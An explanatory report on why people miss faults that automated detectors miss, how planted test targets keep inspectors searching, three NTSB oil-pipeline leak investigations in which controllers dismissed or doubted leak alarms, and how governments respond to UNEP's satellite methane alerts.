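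People keep looking if they expect the machine to miss things, as the students with the miss-prone alert system did in the experiment by Dixon and colleagues. But the researchers had warned those students, and the system's frequent misses kept reminding them. Users of a detector that misses one fault every 40 days get hardly any reminders. They rely on it because it has worked well, and the better it performs, the fewer chances they have to find out where it fails.

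### What a second check adds

Suppose the detector finds 95% of faults and a person working alone would find 80%. If they missed faults independently, the person would catch 80% of the detector's misses, and only 1% of all faults would escape both. Now suppose the person finds only 40% of what the detector misses. Then

combined detection = 95% + (5% × 40%) = 97%

and 3% of faults escape, three times as many as under independent checking.

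| What the person does when the detector is silent | Share of the detector's misses found | Combined detection | Missed per 10,000 faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never looks | 0% | 95% | 500 |
| Looks less, and at harder faults | 40% | 97% | 300 |
| Searches independently | 80% | 99% | 100 |

The reviewer's 80% detection rate is a poor guide to how much the second check will help, because it covers all faults, including the many easy ones that the detector would have caught anyway. The relevant figure is the share of the detector's misses that the reviewer finds. It can be low for two reasons. The faults that get past the detector may be harder for anyone to see, so even a careful reviewer would find only 60% of them. The reviewer may also look properly at only two thirds of the cases where the detector raises no alert, which would reduce the 60% to 40%. Persuading the reviewer to look properly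 at all of them would raise the share of faults caught by either the detector or the reviewer to 98%. Getting to 99% would require better evidence, such as a photograph from another angle.

Human searchers' misses also overlap. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* describes an experiment in which people searched the same displays twice. In one set of displays, they missed the same target both times in 12.8% of cases, compared with the 6.8% expected if misses were random. Two different people often miss the same things too, which Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cite as a weakness of having two radiologists read each mammogram.

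A pipeline controller is even less able to act as a second check, because the controller sees the same readings that the leak detection software uses. In the accident reports that Shaw and colleagues counted, controllers were the first to identify only 10 of the 142 releases known to have been discovered by means other than software. They could not have spotted many of the others by watching more closely, which is a reason to send a patrol or use a different kind of sensor.

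The table assumes that people act on every real alert. If they dismissed one in ten, combined detection would fall from 97% to 87.5%, and the number of missed faults per 10,000 would rise from 300 to 1,250. Independent searching would find only 200 of the faults the machine misses. So a company with limited staff may gain more by making sure people act on alerts than by asking them to search where the machine has found nothing. A better detector can also achieve less than expected. If the new one finds 97% of faults but the person then stops looking, combined detection stays at 97%.

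Whether a second search is worthwhile depends heavily on how long each check takes. At one fault per 39,000 silent checks, a reviewer who catches 40% of faults must go through about 98,000 checks to find one. At ten seconds per check, that takes 272 hours. If the fault would have cost $1 million, each hour of reviewing saves about $3,700. At ten minutes per check, the search takes more than 16,000 hours and saves about $60 an hour, which may not cover an engineer's pay. It can therefore be reasonable not to search silent equipment. The company needs to decide which equipment justifies a second look instead of leaving each person to decide during a busy shift.

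### Inserting known faults

The best-studied way to keep people searching is to plant targets that the organisation already knows about. Airports do this with threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. When the screener reports a suspicious item, the system immediately shows whether it was a test. If it was, the screener looks at the bag again without the added item.

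Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether adding displays known to contain a target helps people find the real targets. In one experiment, 32 students searched for a T or an O among similar letters. Each target appeared in 10% of the 150 ordinary displays. In one block, the researchers added 50 displays that always contained a target and told the students afterwards where it was. The students found 75.6% of the real targets in that block, compared with 68.0% in a block without the added displays, and gave no more false alarms. Eye tracking showed that they improved mainly because they looked at more of the targets. The share they never looked at fell from 17.8% to 12.5%, but they were no better at recognising a target once they had looked at it.

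The improvement did not extend to other kinds of target. In another experiment, all the added displays contained one of the two targets, and students became no better at finding the other. A company that tests its reviewers only with photographs of oil stains should not expect them to find more cracks. The test set needs to include every important kind of fault, including the rare ones, which are the hardest to collect pictures of.

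Caruso and colleagues found that feedback makes people stricter. It helps here because feedback on the added images confirms that there was a target, whereas feedback on ordinary images mostly confirms that there was none. Becker and colleagues concluded from a further experiment that the added images work by making targets seem more common, and not through feedback alone.

Other experiments reduced misses but increased false alarms. In one by Wolfe and colleagues, people searched 1,000 X-ray images of bags, 2% of which contained a target. The researchers inserted ten bursts of 40 images, half of which contained one. The bursts eliminated the extra misses that occur when targets are rare, but false alarms rose. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that this was the only one of seven remedies the team tried that improved detection. The others included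 forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. The bursts' benefit also wears off within a few dozen images, according to Chen and Howe, who therefore spread their own test cases throughout the work.

Chen and Howe had volunteers search simulated mammograms for abnormalities. In one arrangement, two people viewed each image, as in Australian breast screening. In the other, one person viewed each image, and the time saved went into viewing extra images that always had a target. This raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. People then found more of the real targets but raised more false alarms, with no convincing gain in sensitivity. In the first of the two experiments, which used letters on a noisy background, the average time people took to decide that an image had no target also rose from 13.5 to 22.8 seconds. Chen and Howe advised against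 a clinical trial.

The two sets of results may differ because a T is easy to recognise once someone has looked at it. A faint shadow on a mammogram, or a dark patch under a valve, can remain doubtful however long a person looks, and someone who expects more faults will report more of these doubtful cases. In industrial inspection, reporting them can still be worthwhile if they are easy to check.

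Test cases also measure how well people search, but the scores overstate how many real items they find. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million test images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system added a test item to 2.9% of bags. Screeners who did well on the test images were also more likely to find real prohibited items that auditors tried to smuggle through. On average, though, screeners found only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the test images.

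One reason for the gap is that some test images look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, found visible flaws in about one in six, such as a bomb lying at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. They estimated that without misaligned items, screeners would have missed 12.8% of the test threats instead of 11.7%. That effect is small, but an inspection company that pastes the same picture of rust onto many photographs could make it more obvious which ones are tests.

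Buser and colleagues found that about 100 test cases per screener were enough for a rough comparison between screeners. Decisions with consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining, needed more. As average scores rose over the four years, the number needed for a rough comparison increased to 189, because most screeners were doing well and the remaining differences were small. Some of the improvement may have come from screeners recognising old test images.

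At the same rate of 2.9%, a person who reviews 980 silent checks a day would see about 28 test cases and reach 100 in four days. At ten seconds each, the tests would take about five minutes a day. Shell's robot recorded only about 11 points a day, so its reviewer would need roughly ten months to reach 100. A small operation would have to insert tests more often, or use them to keep reviewers alert without ranking the reviewers.

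To keep people searching when the detector raises no alert, a company has to choose test faults that the detector misses. If the detector highlights every test fault, reviewers will learn that they can safely wait for the highlight. Using missed faults also lets the company measure what share of them reviewers find, which it needs to estimate how many faults the detector and reviewers catch together. If reviewers find 40 out of 100, the true share is probably between 30% and 50%.

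Buser and colleagues warn that screeners may wrongly assume a bag is safe when the system tells them it contains no test item. They recommend continuing to send real items through the checkpoint as well. An inspection company could do the same by putting a heated plate or a harmless gas source on a robot's route, as researchers did with gas sources on Mount Etna. That would test the robot and the detector along with the person. A simulated leak is riskier in a live control room, because a controller may believe it and shut down the line, or may hesitate over a real leak after suspecting a test.

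## How people judge an alarm: three oil leaks in which pumping went on

During oil leaks in Michigan in 2010 and off California in 2021, controllers noticed alarms at once, spent hours investigating them and still concluded that they were false. In a third leak, off Louisiana in 2023, no alarm sounded, but the controller saw readings that pointed to a leak and doubted them. The NTSB investigated all three.

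### San Pedro Bay: eight alarms and seven restarts

The San Pedro Bay Pipeline carries crude oil 17 miles from Platform Elly, off southern California, to a pump station in Long Beach. The NTSB's *Anchor Strike of Underwater Pipeline and Eventual Crude Oil Release* (2024) found that two container ships had dragged their anchors across the pipeline during a storm in January 2021. Nobody told the operator, Beta Offshore. Cracks grew in the dented steel for eight months, and on 1 October the pipe began to leak nearly five nautical miles from the coast.

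Beta's two controllers worked alternating 12-hour shifts on the platform. That afternoon both were at work because a tank that separates water from oil had malfunctioned. The mixture in the pipeline was about half water, instead of the usual 0.5%. Staff fixed the tank at about 16:00, and the first leak alarm came ten minutes later.

| Leak alarm | Pump off | What the crew did next | Pump on again |
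|---|---|---|---|
| 16:10 | About 17:10 | Let the line settle | About 17:40 |
| 17:52 | 17:53 | Looked for a leak on the platform | 19:03 |
| 19:15 | 19:42 | Rebooted the leak detection system | 20:29 |
| 20:39 | 20:43 | Waited, then changed to another flow meter | 21:12 |
| 21:23 | 21:24 | Found no fault in the platform's meters or valves | About 21:44 |
| 22:01 | 22:33 | Waited | 23:15 |
| 23:30 | About 02:20 | Sent a boat to search in the dark | 05:11 |
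| 05:28 | 06:04 | Sent the boat again in daylight | Stayed off |

At 08:09, the second boat search found a slick 60 feet wide and a mile and a half long. The NTSB estimated that 588 barrels of oil had leaked and the damage, including the clean-up, came to $160 million. The table counts each series of signals as one alarm, as the NTSB did. PHMSA, the pipeline regulator, counted every signal separately and got 83.

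The pump ran for about seven of the 14 hours between the first alarm and the final stop. Each of the seven restarts was followed by a new alarm within 10 to 17 minutes. A leak could have caused these alarms, but so could the restarts themselves, because readings at the two ends of this line always diverge for a few minutes after a pump starts. The first alarm is harder to explain this way because the pump was already running, and so is the third, because it did not clear during 27 minutes of further pumping.

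PHMSA determined that about 34 barrels leaked in the first five minutes after the alarm. The NTSB compares this with the final total of 588 barrels and concludes that a prompt shutdown would have made the spill much smaller. That is probably right, but a shutdown would not have prevented all of the other 554 barrels from leaking, because oil can keep escaping from a pipe after the pump stops. The next morning, Beta's staff needed up to two hours to lower the pressure enough for seawater to flow in instead of oil flowing out.

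### How each check seemed to confirm a false alarm

The controllers blamed the first alarm on the water in the line. This was a reasonable guess, since the water was abnormal and had arrived that afternoon. They told investigators that they had also put many of the night's other abnormal readings down to the water, which let them dismiss those readings.

The crew then had a second reason to doubt the alarm, because the leak detection system placed the leak at Mile 0, the platform itself. A field operator inspected the pumps, the meters and the pipe down to the waterline, and found no oil. This showed only that the platform had no visible leak, but the crew took it as a sign that the alarm was false.

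The controllers used the estimated location of the leak to dismiss the alarm, though they had more reason to distrust the location than the alarm. The system estimated the location from two pressure meters, one at each end of the line. According to Beta's spill plan, the estimate was accurate to within 5% of the distance between the meters, or about 0.9 miles, for leaks of more than a fifth of the flow, and less accurate for smaller leaks.

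Communication losses seemed to be another explanation for the leak alarm. The microwave link between the platform and the shore often dropped out, and each loss of ten seconds or more raised its own alarm. The day controller told investigators that the leak alarm seemed like one more of these faults, because "it happens to us all the time". The NTSB compared the records and found no correlation between communication-loss alarms and leak alarms. The crew could have seen a hint of this at the time. The link had been failing all day, with six alarms in one two-hour period, but the first leak alarm came only at 16:10.

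Two of the crew's own checks pointed towards a leak. The controller switched to the other flow meter, which should have stopped the alarms if a faulty meter had caused them, but the next alarm came 11 minutes after the restart. Between 00:20 and 02:20, staff at both ends of the line read their meters every half hour and compared the totals. Each hour, 16 to 20 barrels left the platform but did not reach shore.

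Beta's manual procedure may have made that gap look acceptable. It allowed a difference of up to 5% over one hour, or 1.5% over a day. A gap of 20 barrels an hour exceeds the hourly limit only if the line is carrying fewer than 400 barrels an hour. Beta had written the procedure for times when communication between the platform and the shore had broken down, which was not the case that night. After the calculation, the crew did stop the pump and call for a boat.

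The boat's crew searched the water above the pipeline with a spotlight and flashlights, and tried to smell oil. They reported at 05:10 that they had found nothing, and the night controller restarted the pump one minute later. A search in the dark can easily miss a slick, so finding nothing should have changed the controller's opinion only slightly. Sunrise was 97 minutes away, and the same boat found the oil within about an hour of starting its daylight search.

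PHMSA also found that the pipeline superintendent had told the controller to put the leak detection system into "sleep" mode, which disables it and suppresses its alarms. The company's procedures gave the superintendent no authority to direct the controller. Beta's parent company, Amplify, was contesting PHMSA's findings in October 2023 and denied any violations.

### Reports that never reached the operator

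At 18:13 a ship's crew had noticed an oil sheen about two miles from the leak. They reported it to the Coast Guard at 18:30 and then to the National Response Center, which takes reports of spills across the United States. They estimated that the slick was two miles long and 100 metres wide. Officials decided that they could not investigate until morning, because their boats were supporting an air show, crews needed rest and oil is hard to find at night.

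At 18:58 analysts at NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, noticed a possible slick on a satellite image, less than three miles from the pipeline. They classed it as an anomaly, their term for a faint feature that looks unnatural but has no known source. NOAA reported it to the response centre at 01:57, seven hours later.

The response centre passed the satellite report to the federal offshore safety regulator but did not tell Beta about either sighting, and no rule required it to. The NTSB explains that nobody yet knew where the oil had come from. Any of the many ships in San Pedro Bay might have spilled it. But Beta's crew knew of a possible leak and lacked the evidence of oil that the authorities had. Six of the seven restarts came after the ship's report to the Coast Guard.

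A call to every pipeline operator near the slick might therefore have ended the pumping that evening. Beta has since agreed, in federal and state plea deals, to report every leak alarm immediately to California's emergency warning centre. The authorities could then match an alarm with a sighting, provided somebody there compares the two.

### Marshall: one explanation through three shifts

The Michigan accident is the 843,444-gallon Enbridge spill that API/AOPL and the accident data described so differently. Enbridge ran the pipeline, Line 6B, from a control centre in Edmonton, Canada. The line ruptured near the town of Marshall at 17:58 on 25 July 2010, in the last minute of a planned shutdown, according to the NTSB.

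Several alarms appeared within seconds, and a severe leak alarm followed within five minutes. An analyst who interpreted the leak detection software for the controllers blamed column separation, in which a vapour bubble forms in a pipe only partly filled with liquid. This can happen after a shutdown, and it had happened on Line 6B three times in the previous 12 months, according to Inside Climate News' *Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline —Twice*. But the bubble usually forms where the ground rises or falls, and the land around Marshall was fairly flat.

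The leak alarm soon cleared, and the controllers stopped worrying about the low pressure. But the software compares flows, and the shutdown had stopped the oil flowing, so the alarm would have cleared with or without a leak. The staff at San Pedro Bay were also reassured by something that would have happened either way.

The night shift took over without hearing about the leak alarm. The new controller knew that one pump station was out of service for an in-line inspection, and so expected a difficult startup. The controller restarted the line at 04:04 and got another leak alarm eight minutes later. A second analyst again diagnosed column separation, then noticed that nobody had adjusted the software for the closed valves at the idle station. This error was real, and it gave the staff another reason to discount the alarms.

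Enbridge required staff to shut down if they could not restore a separated column within ten minutes. The company adopted the limit after a 1.7-million-gallon spill in Minnesota in 1991, when the Edmonton staff had also blamed column separation and faulty instruments, according to the NTSB account quoted by The Tyee (2012). In 2010 a colleague showed the shift lead a draft procedure that allowed extra time to fill the line, and the shift lead estimated that filling it would take about 20 minutes.

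The staff could use this estimate to test their explanation. If the pipe was only partly empty, the pressure should have recovered once enough oil had gone in. After almost an hour of pumping, the pressure just downstream of Marshall was still no higher than 3 pounds per square inch, compared with 486 before the rupture. Oil was entering the line at about 396,000 gallons an hour, but only 71,062 gallons had reached the terminal at Sarnia. The controller told a colleague there that the line either had drained or was leaking, and shut it down at 05:03.

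The shift lead then called a supervisor, who thought they could either treat the alarms as a leak or attribute them to column separation and try again. The analyst called the alarm false because the software was unreliable during column separation. This reasoning was circular, since nobody had established that column separation had occurred. It also made the explanation almost impossible to disprove, because any further leak alarm could be explained the same way. The supervisor advised trying again.

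The second restart, at 07:20, lasted about half an hour and failed in the same way. The controller said something about it "feels wrong". The Sarnia operator had also raised the possibility of a leak, and told investigators that the analyst had dismissed it. The two restarts put 683,436 gallons into the broken pipe, 81% of the total spill. If the staff had left the line shut, the spill would have been about 160,000 gallons.

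On the third shift a controller looked back through the pressure records, saw the sudden drop at Marshall and told the shift lead. The control centre asked a regional manager whether to send someone to walk the line. The manager thought this unnecessary, partly because "We haven't had any phone calls", and approved a third restart.

People near the leak had been calling the local emergency number since 21:25 the previous evening to report a smell of gas or oil. Firefighters had searched with an instrument that would probably detect the oil only from very close, and found nothing. When more people called, the dispatcher told them that the fire department had already been out. None of these calls reached Enbridge. At 11:17 a gas company worker called the control centre to say that oil was flowing into a creek, and staff began closing valves within a minute.

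### Main Pass: a leak on the screen and no alarm

On the evening of 15 November 2023, an 18-inch pipeline southeast of Venice, Louisiana, began to leak after underwater landslides moved it and a fitting lost its seal. About 1.1 million gallons of crude oil escaped, roughly 45 times as much as at San Pedro Bay. The NTSB's *Third Coast Infrastructure LLC Crude Oil Release* found that the SCADA system had shown signs of the leak for more than 11 hours without alerting the controller.

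The controller noticed the pressure changing at about 18:45, according to the Associated Press's *NTSB says company failed to shut down oil pipeline* (2025). Less oil was leaving the line than entering it. The controller said that a supervisor had recommended against shutting down as the pressure fell. By about 00:30 no oil was coming out, but the controller and colleagues still blamed the equipment. The day shift saw the trend, began the shutdown at about 06:30 and finished it at 09:00.

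If oil had escaped at a constant rate from 19:00 until the shutdown was complete, about 470,000 gallons would have leaked in the six hours after the flow reached zero. The real amount was probably larger, because the falling output suggests the leak was growing. An ordinary comparison of inflow and outflow would have raised an alarm long before then. The operator has since added such a comparison, with a tolerance based on past flow patterns.

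The US Department of Transportation proposed a penalty of $9,622,054 against Panther Operating Company, the line's operator, the largest ever proposed in a pipeline safety case. Oil & Gas Journal's *NTSB* reported that the $3.7 million penalty PHMSA proposed against Enbridge after the Marshall spill had also been a record.

The Main Pass controller noticed the imbalance without an alarm and asked for advice. An alarm would have forced the controller to respond, and might have made it harder for the supervisor to recommend waiting. But San Pedro Bay and Marshall had working leak alarms, and staff there also mistakenly blamed the equipment. The new alarm will help most if a controller overlooks a falling trend, and less if the controller sees the trend but already has a harmless explanation for it.

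### Was it alarm fatigue?

"Alarm fatigue" is a tempting label for these accidents, but it cannot apply to Main Pass, where there was no leak alarm to ignore.

The San Pedro Bay leak fits this pattern in part. Both controllers had experienced false indications, and the NTSB lists the frequent communication-loss alarms among the reasons they misjudged the leak alarms. But they still responded to the leak alarms by watching the leak indicators, inspecting equipment, calling in the superintendent and hiring a boat. They also did not become steadily slower to stop the pump, taking an hour after the first alarm, one minute after the second and fifth, and 32 minutes after the sixth. The longest delay, nearly three hours after the seventh, was mostly time spent on the manual calculation.

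In the experiments on false alarms, people answered fewer alarms or answered them later. Beta's controllers answered every alarm but reached the wrong conclusion. Past false alarms probably made that conclusion more plausible. They may also have made the controllers less careful in judging the results of their checks, a form of alarm fatigue that cannot be detected from response times. To find out, an investigator would need to know how the same crew had handled leak alarms when false ones were rarer.

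At Marshall, too, staff discussed the alarms at length and consulted specialists and managers. Three earlier episodes of column separation had made it a familiar explanation for such alarms. A controller can learn from such episodes that a pattern is harmless without becoming tired of alarms in general.

The day controller at San Pedro Bay was also short of sleep. The controller had worked from about 06:00 on 30 September until about 01:00 the next morning, slept for roughly two and a half hours and returned to the desk at about 05:00. The NTSB concluded that the lack of sleep had probably affected the controller but had not caused the mistake, because the other controller had agreed with the decisions and the two had assessed the alarms and acted on them together. This argument is weaker for the later part of the night. By the last restart, the night controller had been awake for some 15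 hours, since about 14:00.

The NTSB blamed insufficient training instead. Beta's controllers had received no formal training on the leak detection system, and the company had no records of practising an emergency shutdown in the previous five years. This explanation is plausible, because someone who understood how poorly the system located small leaks would have trusted the Mile 0 location less. But the investigation could not compare these controllers with better-trained ones in the same situation. The NTSB also cited inadequate training at Marshall, yet the mistaken explanation there came from the analysts whose job was to interpret the software. Technical knowledge may even make it easier to think of reasons an alarm could be false.

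Experience did not prevent the mistakes either. The night controller at San Pedro Bay had worked in offshore production for over 43 years, and the controller on duty when Line 6B ruptured had 29 years' experience of running pipelines. Senior staff did not correct the mistakes, perhaps because they usually heard the explanation along with the readings. The people who recognised the problem at Main Pass, and the one who found the pressure drop at Marshall, had just started a shift and looked at the trend over several hours. But a new shift does not always catch the problem. Marshall's second shift started without knowing about the first leak alarm, and pumped most of the oil that leaked.

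### An alarm can be probably false and still justify a shutdown

The controllers may have been right to think at first that the alarms were probably false. The pipeline safety expert Richard Kuprewicz told Inside Climate News that 99 in 100 leak alarms are false. His figure is a rough estimate, but it can show how much each check at San Pedro Bay should have changed the crew's opinion.

Bayes' rule is easiest to apply here in terms of odds:

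odds of a leak after a check = odds before × (chance of that result with a leak ÷ chance of that result without one)

By Kuprewicz's figure, the odds of a leak after the first alarm are 1 to 99. Suppose an inspection of the platform would find 95% of the leaks there. If every leak that the system places at Mile 0 is at the platform, finding no oil divides the odds by 20. If only half are, the inspection would miss about 52% of these leaks, and finding no oil roughly halves the odds.

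The next table also assumes that a gap like the one in the manual calculation is 20 times as likely with a leak as without one, and that a boat has a 30% chance of finding a slick in the dark. The table counts the eight alarms as one, because if the water had caused the first, it could have caused the others too.

| Probability of a leak | If Mile 0 is always right | If Mile 0 is right half the time |
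|---|---|---|
| After the first alarm | 1% | 1% |
| After finding no oil at the platform | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| After the manual calculation | 1% | 10% |
| After the night search | 0.7% | 7% |

Trusting the location makes a leak seem about ten times less likely, and that error carries through every later step. Even so, the crew would have had good reason to keep the pump off if they had put the chance of a leak at under 1%. If staying shut until someone could search in daylight would have cost $50,000, the earlier figure for stopping a pipeline, and prevented half of the $160 million in damage, then by the cost rule the crew should have kept the pump off at any chance of a leak above about 1 in 1,600. Only the 0.05% figure in the table is below that.

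By 05:11 much of the oil had already escaped, so there was less left to save. At a 0.7% chance of a leak, waiting for daylight would still have been worthwhile if a leak would otherwise have done more than about $7 million of further damage. At a 7% chance, that threshold falls to about $700,000. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that the crew had to judge both whether the alarm was real and how sure they needed to be before pumping again. They seem to have treated these as one decision.

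Restarting the line to test for a leak also risked spilling more oil. At Marshall, each attempt to see whether the line would fill pushed more oil through the rupture. Sending someone to walk the line, which the regional manager thought unnecessary, would have tested the same explanation without adding to the spill.

### Alarms that people judge correctly

The NTSB grouped these three accidents because controllers in each had failed to shut down a pipeline when its readings were abnormal. Like the board's 2005 sample, the accidents cannot be used to estimate how often controllers make that mistake. If controllers attribute 100 leak alarms to something other than a leak and are wrong once, an accident investigator will probably study only that case. The controllers may have reasoned the same way in the other 99, where the true cause was something like excess water or a lost signal.

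The accidents also cannot show how often controllers stop in time despite a misleading explanation. The counts by Shaw and colleagues show that software or SCADA was sometimes the first to identify a leak, but not how quickly anyone acted on it or whether the controller had a harmless explanation available.

Hindsight makes the comparison harder still, because an investigator knows that the water was irrelevant and the missing barrels mattered, while the crew had to work this out with both on the screen. Pipeline companies could test how well their controllers tell which readings matter by giving a different crew the readings from old alarms, both true and false, without the outcomes. The test would need to include alarms that ended in a quick shutdown and a small spill, which rarely get a long investigation.

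## Who has to act on an alert, and by when

The controllers at San Pedro Bay and Marshall could stop their own pumps, but other alerts go to people who can't stop the leak themselves. When a satellite detects methane, the main component of natural gas, escaping from an oil field, the first person to hear of it may be a ministry official or a diplomat, who has to find the company responsible and persuade it to look. The leak can go on for months even when experts have checked the alert twice.

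### From a satellite image to a government inbox

The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) runs the Methane Alert and Response System (MARS), which has sent free alerts about large methane releases since 2023. The International Energy Agency (IEA) describes how the system works in a guide for governments, *Responding to Satellite Notifications from the Methane Alert and Response System*. Satellites with a wide view first find regions where methane levels are high. Others, with pixels about 30 metres across, then trace a plume to a single facility. Software scans each new image for possible plumes, and at least two analysts review each candidate, checking cloud, wind direction and earlier images of the site. They then match the plume to a facility and a likely operator.

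UNEP emails the government a report with the location, time, estimated emission rate and images, usually between one and seven days after the satellite detected the plume. The email goes to a contact named by the government, called a focal point. If there is none, it goes to the country's permanent representative to UNEP, who UNEP hopes will pass it on. UNEP also writes directly to companies that belong to its methane reporting partnership. After 30 days it publishes the data, including whether anyone replied.

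The software matters because the raw images produce an enormous number of false alarms. Methane absorbs certain infrared wavelengths, so a standard program called a matched filter compares the light from each pixel with methane's pattern. But roads, solar panels and desert dunes can produce a similar pattern. In *Operational machine learning for remote spectroscopic detection of CH4 point sources*, Růžička, Mateo-García and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to outline the real plumes, using thousands of examples that analysts had labelled. They tested the networks on 200 full images containing 311 known plumes, taken by an instrument on the International Space Station.

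| Detector | Plumes found, of 311 | False alarms | False alarms per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched filter with a fixed limit | 225 | 79,273 | 396 |
| One network, also given wind data (average of five) | 220 | 5,644 | 28 |
| Five networks averaged, the version in use | 207 | 1,501 | 7.5 |

The version in use misses 18 of the plumes that the filter found but removes 98% of the filter's false alarms. It misses a third of the known plumes, and nobody can count the ones that the analysts also missed.

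The test images also had unusually many plumes, about 1.5 each. In its first 11 months of use, the system processed 15,968 images from the same instrument, and analysts confirmed 1,990 plumes, or one for every eight images. If the software kept raising 7.5 false alarms per image, there were about 60 for each confirmed plume. The analysts can cope with this because they check on a screen, keep the real plumes and delete everything else in the image with one click. Most of the false alarms that worry a pipeline controller are therefore gone before UNEP sends an alert. The IEA's guide tells officials that MARS detections "are very rarely wrong".

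### How many alerts get an answer

UNEP's *Invisible but not unseen* (2024) reported that just over 1% of more than 1,200 alerts had received a substantive response. The rate rose to about 12% in 2025, according to UNEP's *An Eye on Methane 2025* (2025), which attributed part of the rise to more contact with governments. In June, UNEP (2026) reported a rate of 13%, with ten countries at 80%, and announced a goal of bringing countries up to 80% by 2030. Global Issues' *Satellites can now spot methane leaks in real time* (2026) repeated the 13% figure in July. UNEP next announced, in November, that it had confirmed 46 fixed sources in 13 countries, five of them since June, according to Sustainability Online's *Action to address methane emissions continues to accelerate* (2026). EcoPortal's *El PNUMA anuncia en la COP31 el bloqueo de 46 grandes fuentes* (2026) gives the same count but no new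 response rate, so 13% remains the latest figure.

UNEP counts an alert as answered when the contact sends back information about the event, whether or not anyone has repaired anything. A company may also repair a valve without ever writing to UNEP. So the foreword to UNEP's 2025 report goes too far in treating the unanswered alerts, almost 90% of the total, as leaks that nobody has addressed.

In *Three years of UNEP’s Methane Alert and Response System*, the MARS team (Irakulis-Loitxate, Demeter and colleagues, 2026) counted alerts about more than 1,500 sources. Governments or operators had explained the cause and status of just over 170 (about 11%), and nearly 25 (under 2%) were fixed. Even with the 46 fixes confirmed by November, the fixed share would be about 3%.

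Irakulis-Loitxate and colleagues give a reason not to read this as pure neglect. In the feedback they received, most plumes came from short, permitted events, such as planned maintenance or an emergency release, which ended before any repair was possible. Some operators had made only temporary repairs, and others needed months or years to make lasting ones, so those leaks don't count as fixed yet. This is a fair point, but the feedback covers only about one source in nine and relies on what operators reported, and companies with an innocent explanation probably find it easier to reply.

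The count of fixes may also overstate what the alerts achieved. UNEP includes reductions that MARS "facilitated or verified", and one of them involved a flare at Zaggut in Libya that strong wind blew out on 6 June 2025. The operator relit it about four hours later. UNEP's notices usually take at least a day, so the flare was probably burning again before any notice arrived. Růžička and colleagues nevertheless present this case as a repair that their software made possible. Other cases are more convincing, such as one in Oman where an operator repaired a faulty valve and a leaking flowline within 48 hours of being notified.

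### Why some countries answer and others do not

| Country or group | Sources or alerts answered |
|---|---|
| Argentina, Brazil and Mexico | 100% in 2025 |
| Countries with a named contact, together | Nearly a third |
| Turkmenistan | 21% in 2025 |
| United States | 2% of 350 sources in 2025 |
| 14 countries with no named contact, together | 2%, with nine of them at zero |

The figures for individual countries come from Baker (2026), *UN satellite programme curbs more than 40 methane ‘super-emitters’ since 2023*, and those for groups of countries come from the IEA's guide. Baker calls the American response rate the lowest, but that cannot be right if nine countries answered no alerts.

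Cost explains little of this pattern. Energy Connects' *Polluters Are Starting to Heed to UN Methane Warnings* (2025) reports a response rate at or near 100% for Yemen, a poor country damaged by years of war, as well as for Argentina and Oman. After an alert, Yemen's national oil company found several leaking valves and replaced some with what it had in stock. An operator in Kazakhstan located a leak with soap foam. Fossil fuel operators could cut about 30% of their methane emissions at no net cost, according to IEA's *No sign that global energy-related methane emissions fell in 2025*. Cost better explains slow repairs than failures to reply, because a reply takes a few hours of somebody's time.

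The lack of a named contact clearly matters more. Countries that have named one answer alerts about 15 times as often as those that haven't, and the IEA attributes the difference to naming a contact. Some of the difference must arise because governments willing to answer are also the ones willing to name a contact. But naming a contact doesn't guarantee answers. The United States was on UNEP's 2025 list of countries with a contact, and Colorado and New Mexico were listed separately, yet the US response rate was the same as that of countries without one.

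Operators could also dispute the data. Satellites can measure emissions well, and *Satellites accurately detect methane emissions in large-scale test* (Heath, 2026) reports on one trial of their accuracy. The operator's name on the alert is less reliable, because UNEP infers it from maps and public ownership records, which can be out of date. The IEA advises officials to confirm the operator before they call anyone. A crew that arrives a week later and finds no leak may also conclude there never was one, much as the crew at San Pedro Bay did after searching its platform. The IEA's guide warns officials against this inference, because the source may have been brief or intermittent.

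MARS cannot compel anyone to reply, and the IEA's timetable is voluntary, though Yemen's record suggests that a country can answer without any outside obligation. For the most urgent class, which includes anything above five tonnes an hour, the IEA proposes 24 hours to open a case, another 24 hours to notify the operator, ten days for the operator to find the source and repair it or plan a repair, and 18 more days to verify and record the result. A leak of five tonnes an hour would release 3,600 tonnes over those 30 days. Less urgent classes get 60 or 90 days. The IEA urges governments to give their contacts legal authority to demand answers and repairs.

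By late 2026, the United States and the European Union were moving to roll back or delay binding rules on methane. A 2024 federal rule had set up an American "super-emitter" programme, which gave operators five days to start investigating a report passed on by the Environmental Protection Agency and 15 days to send back their findings. On 27 October 2026 President Trump announced the end of the previous administration's methane regulations. The agency had proposed weaker standards for oil and gas operators and was poised to drop the super-emitter penalties, according to Colman, Weise and Schonhardt (2026), in *New satellites see thousands of methane leaks. Governments shrug*. They also report that the European Union was preparing to delay rules meant to favour imported energy with lower emissions. Regulators in both places argued that the rules threatened energy prices and supply.

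### Alerts with a legal deadline

When a US oil company runs an inspection tool through its pipeline, it gets a list of defects. If the line could affect towns, drinking water or other sensitive places, 49 CFR 195.452 sets deadlines for dealing with the worst of them. For example, if corrosion has eaten away more than 80% of the wall's thickness, the company must repair it immediately, and lower the pressure or shut down the line until the repair is finished. The company has 60 or 180 days to deal with certain dents and less severe defects.

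Here the company that receives the alert owns the pipe, employs the repair crew and is legally required to act, advantages that MARS lacks. But the deadline runs from "discovery", when the company has enough information to know that a defect meets the criteria, and that can be up to 180 days after the inspection. A defect with a 60-day limit can therefore lawfully go unrepaired for 240 days after the tool recorded it, and one with a 180-day limit for 360 days.

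If the company puts a defect in the wrong class, the deadlines may also not apply to it. An in-line inspection in 2005 detected the crack that opened at Marshall in 2010, but Enbridge never dug it up. The NTSB criticised Enbridge's handling of cracks and named weak federal regulation for assessing and repairing them as a contributing cause. One accident is little evidence of how often companies meet their deadlines, but it shows that repair rules can fail to get a crack repaired even when an inspection detects it years before it opens.

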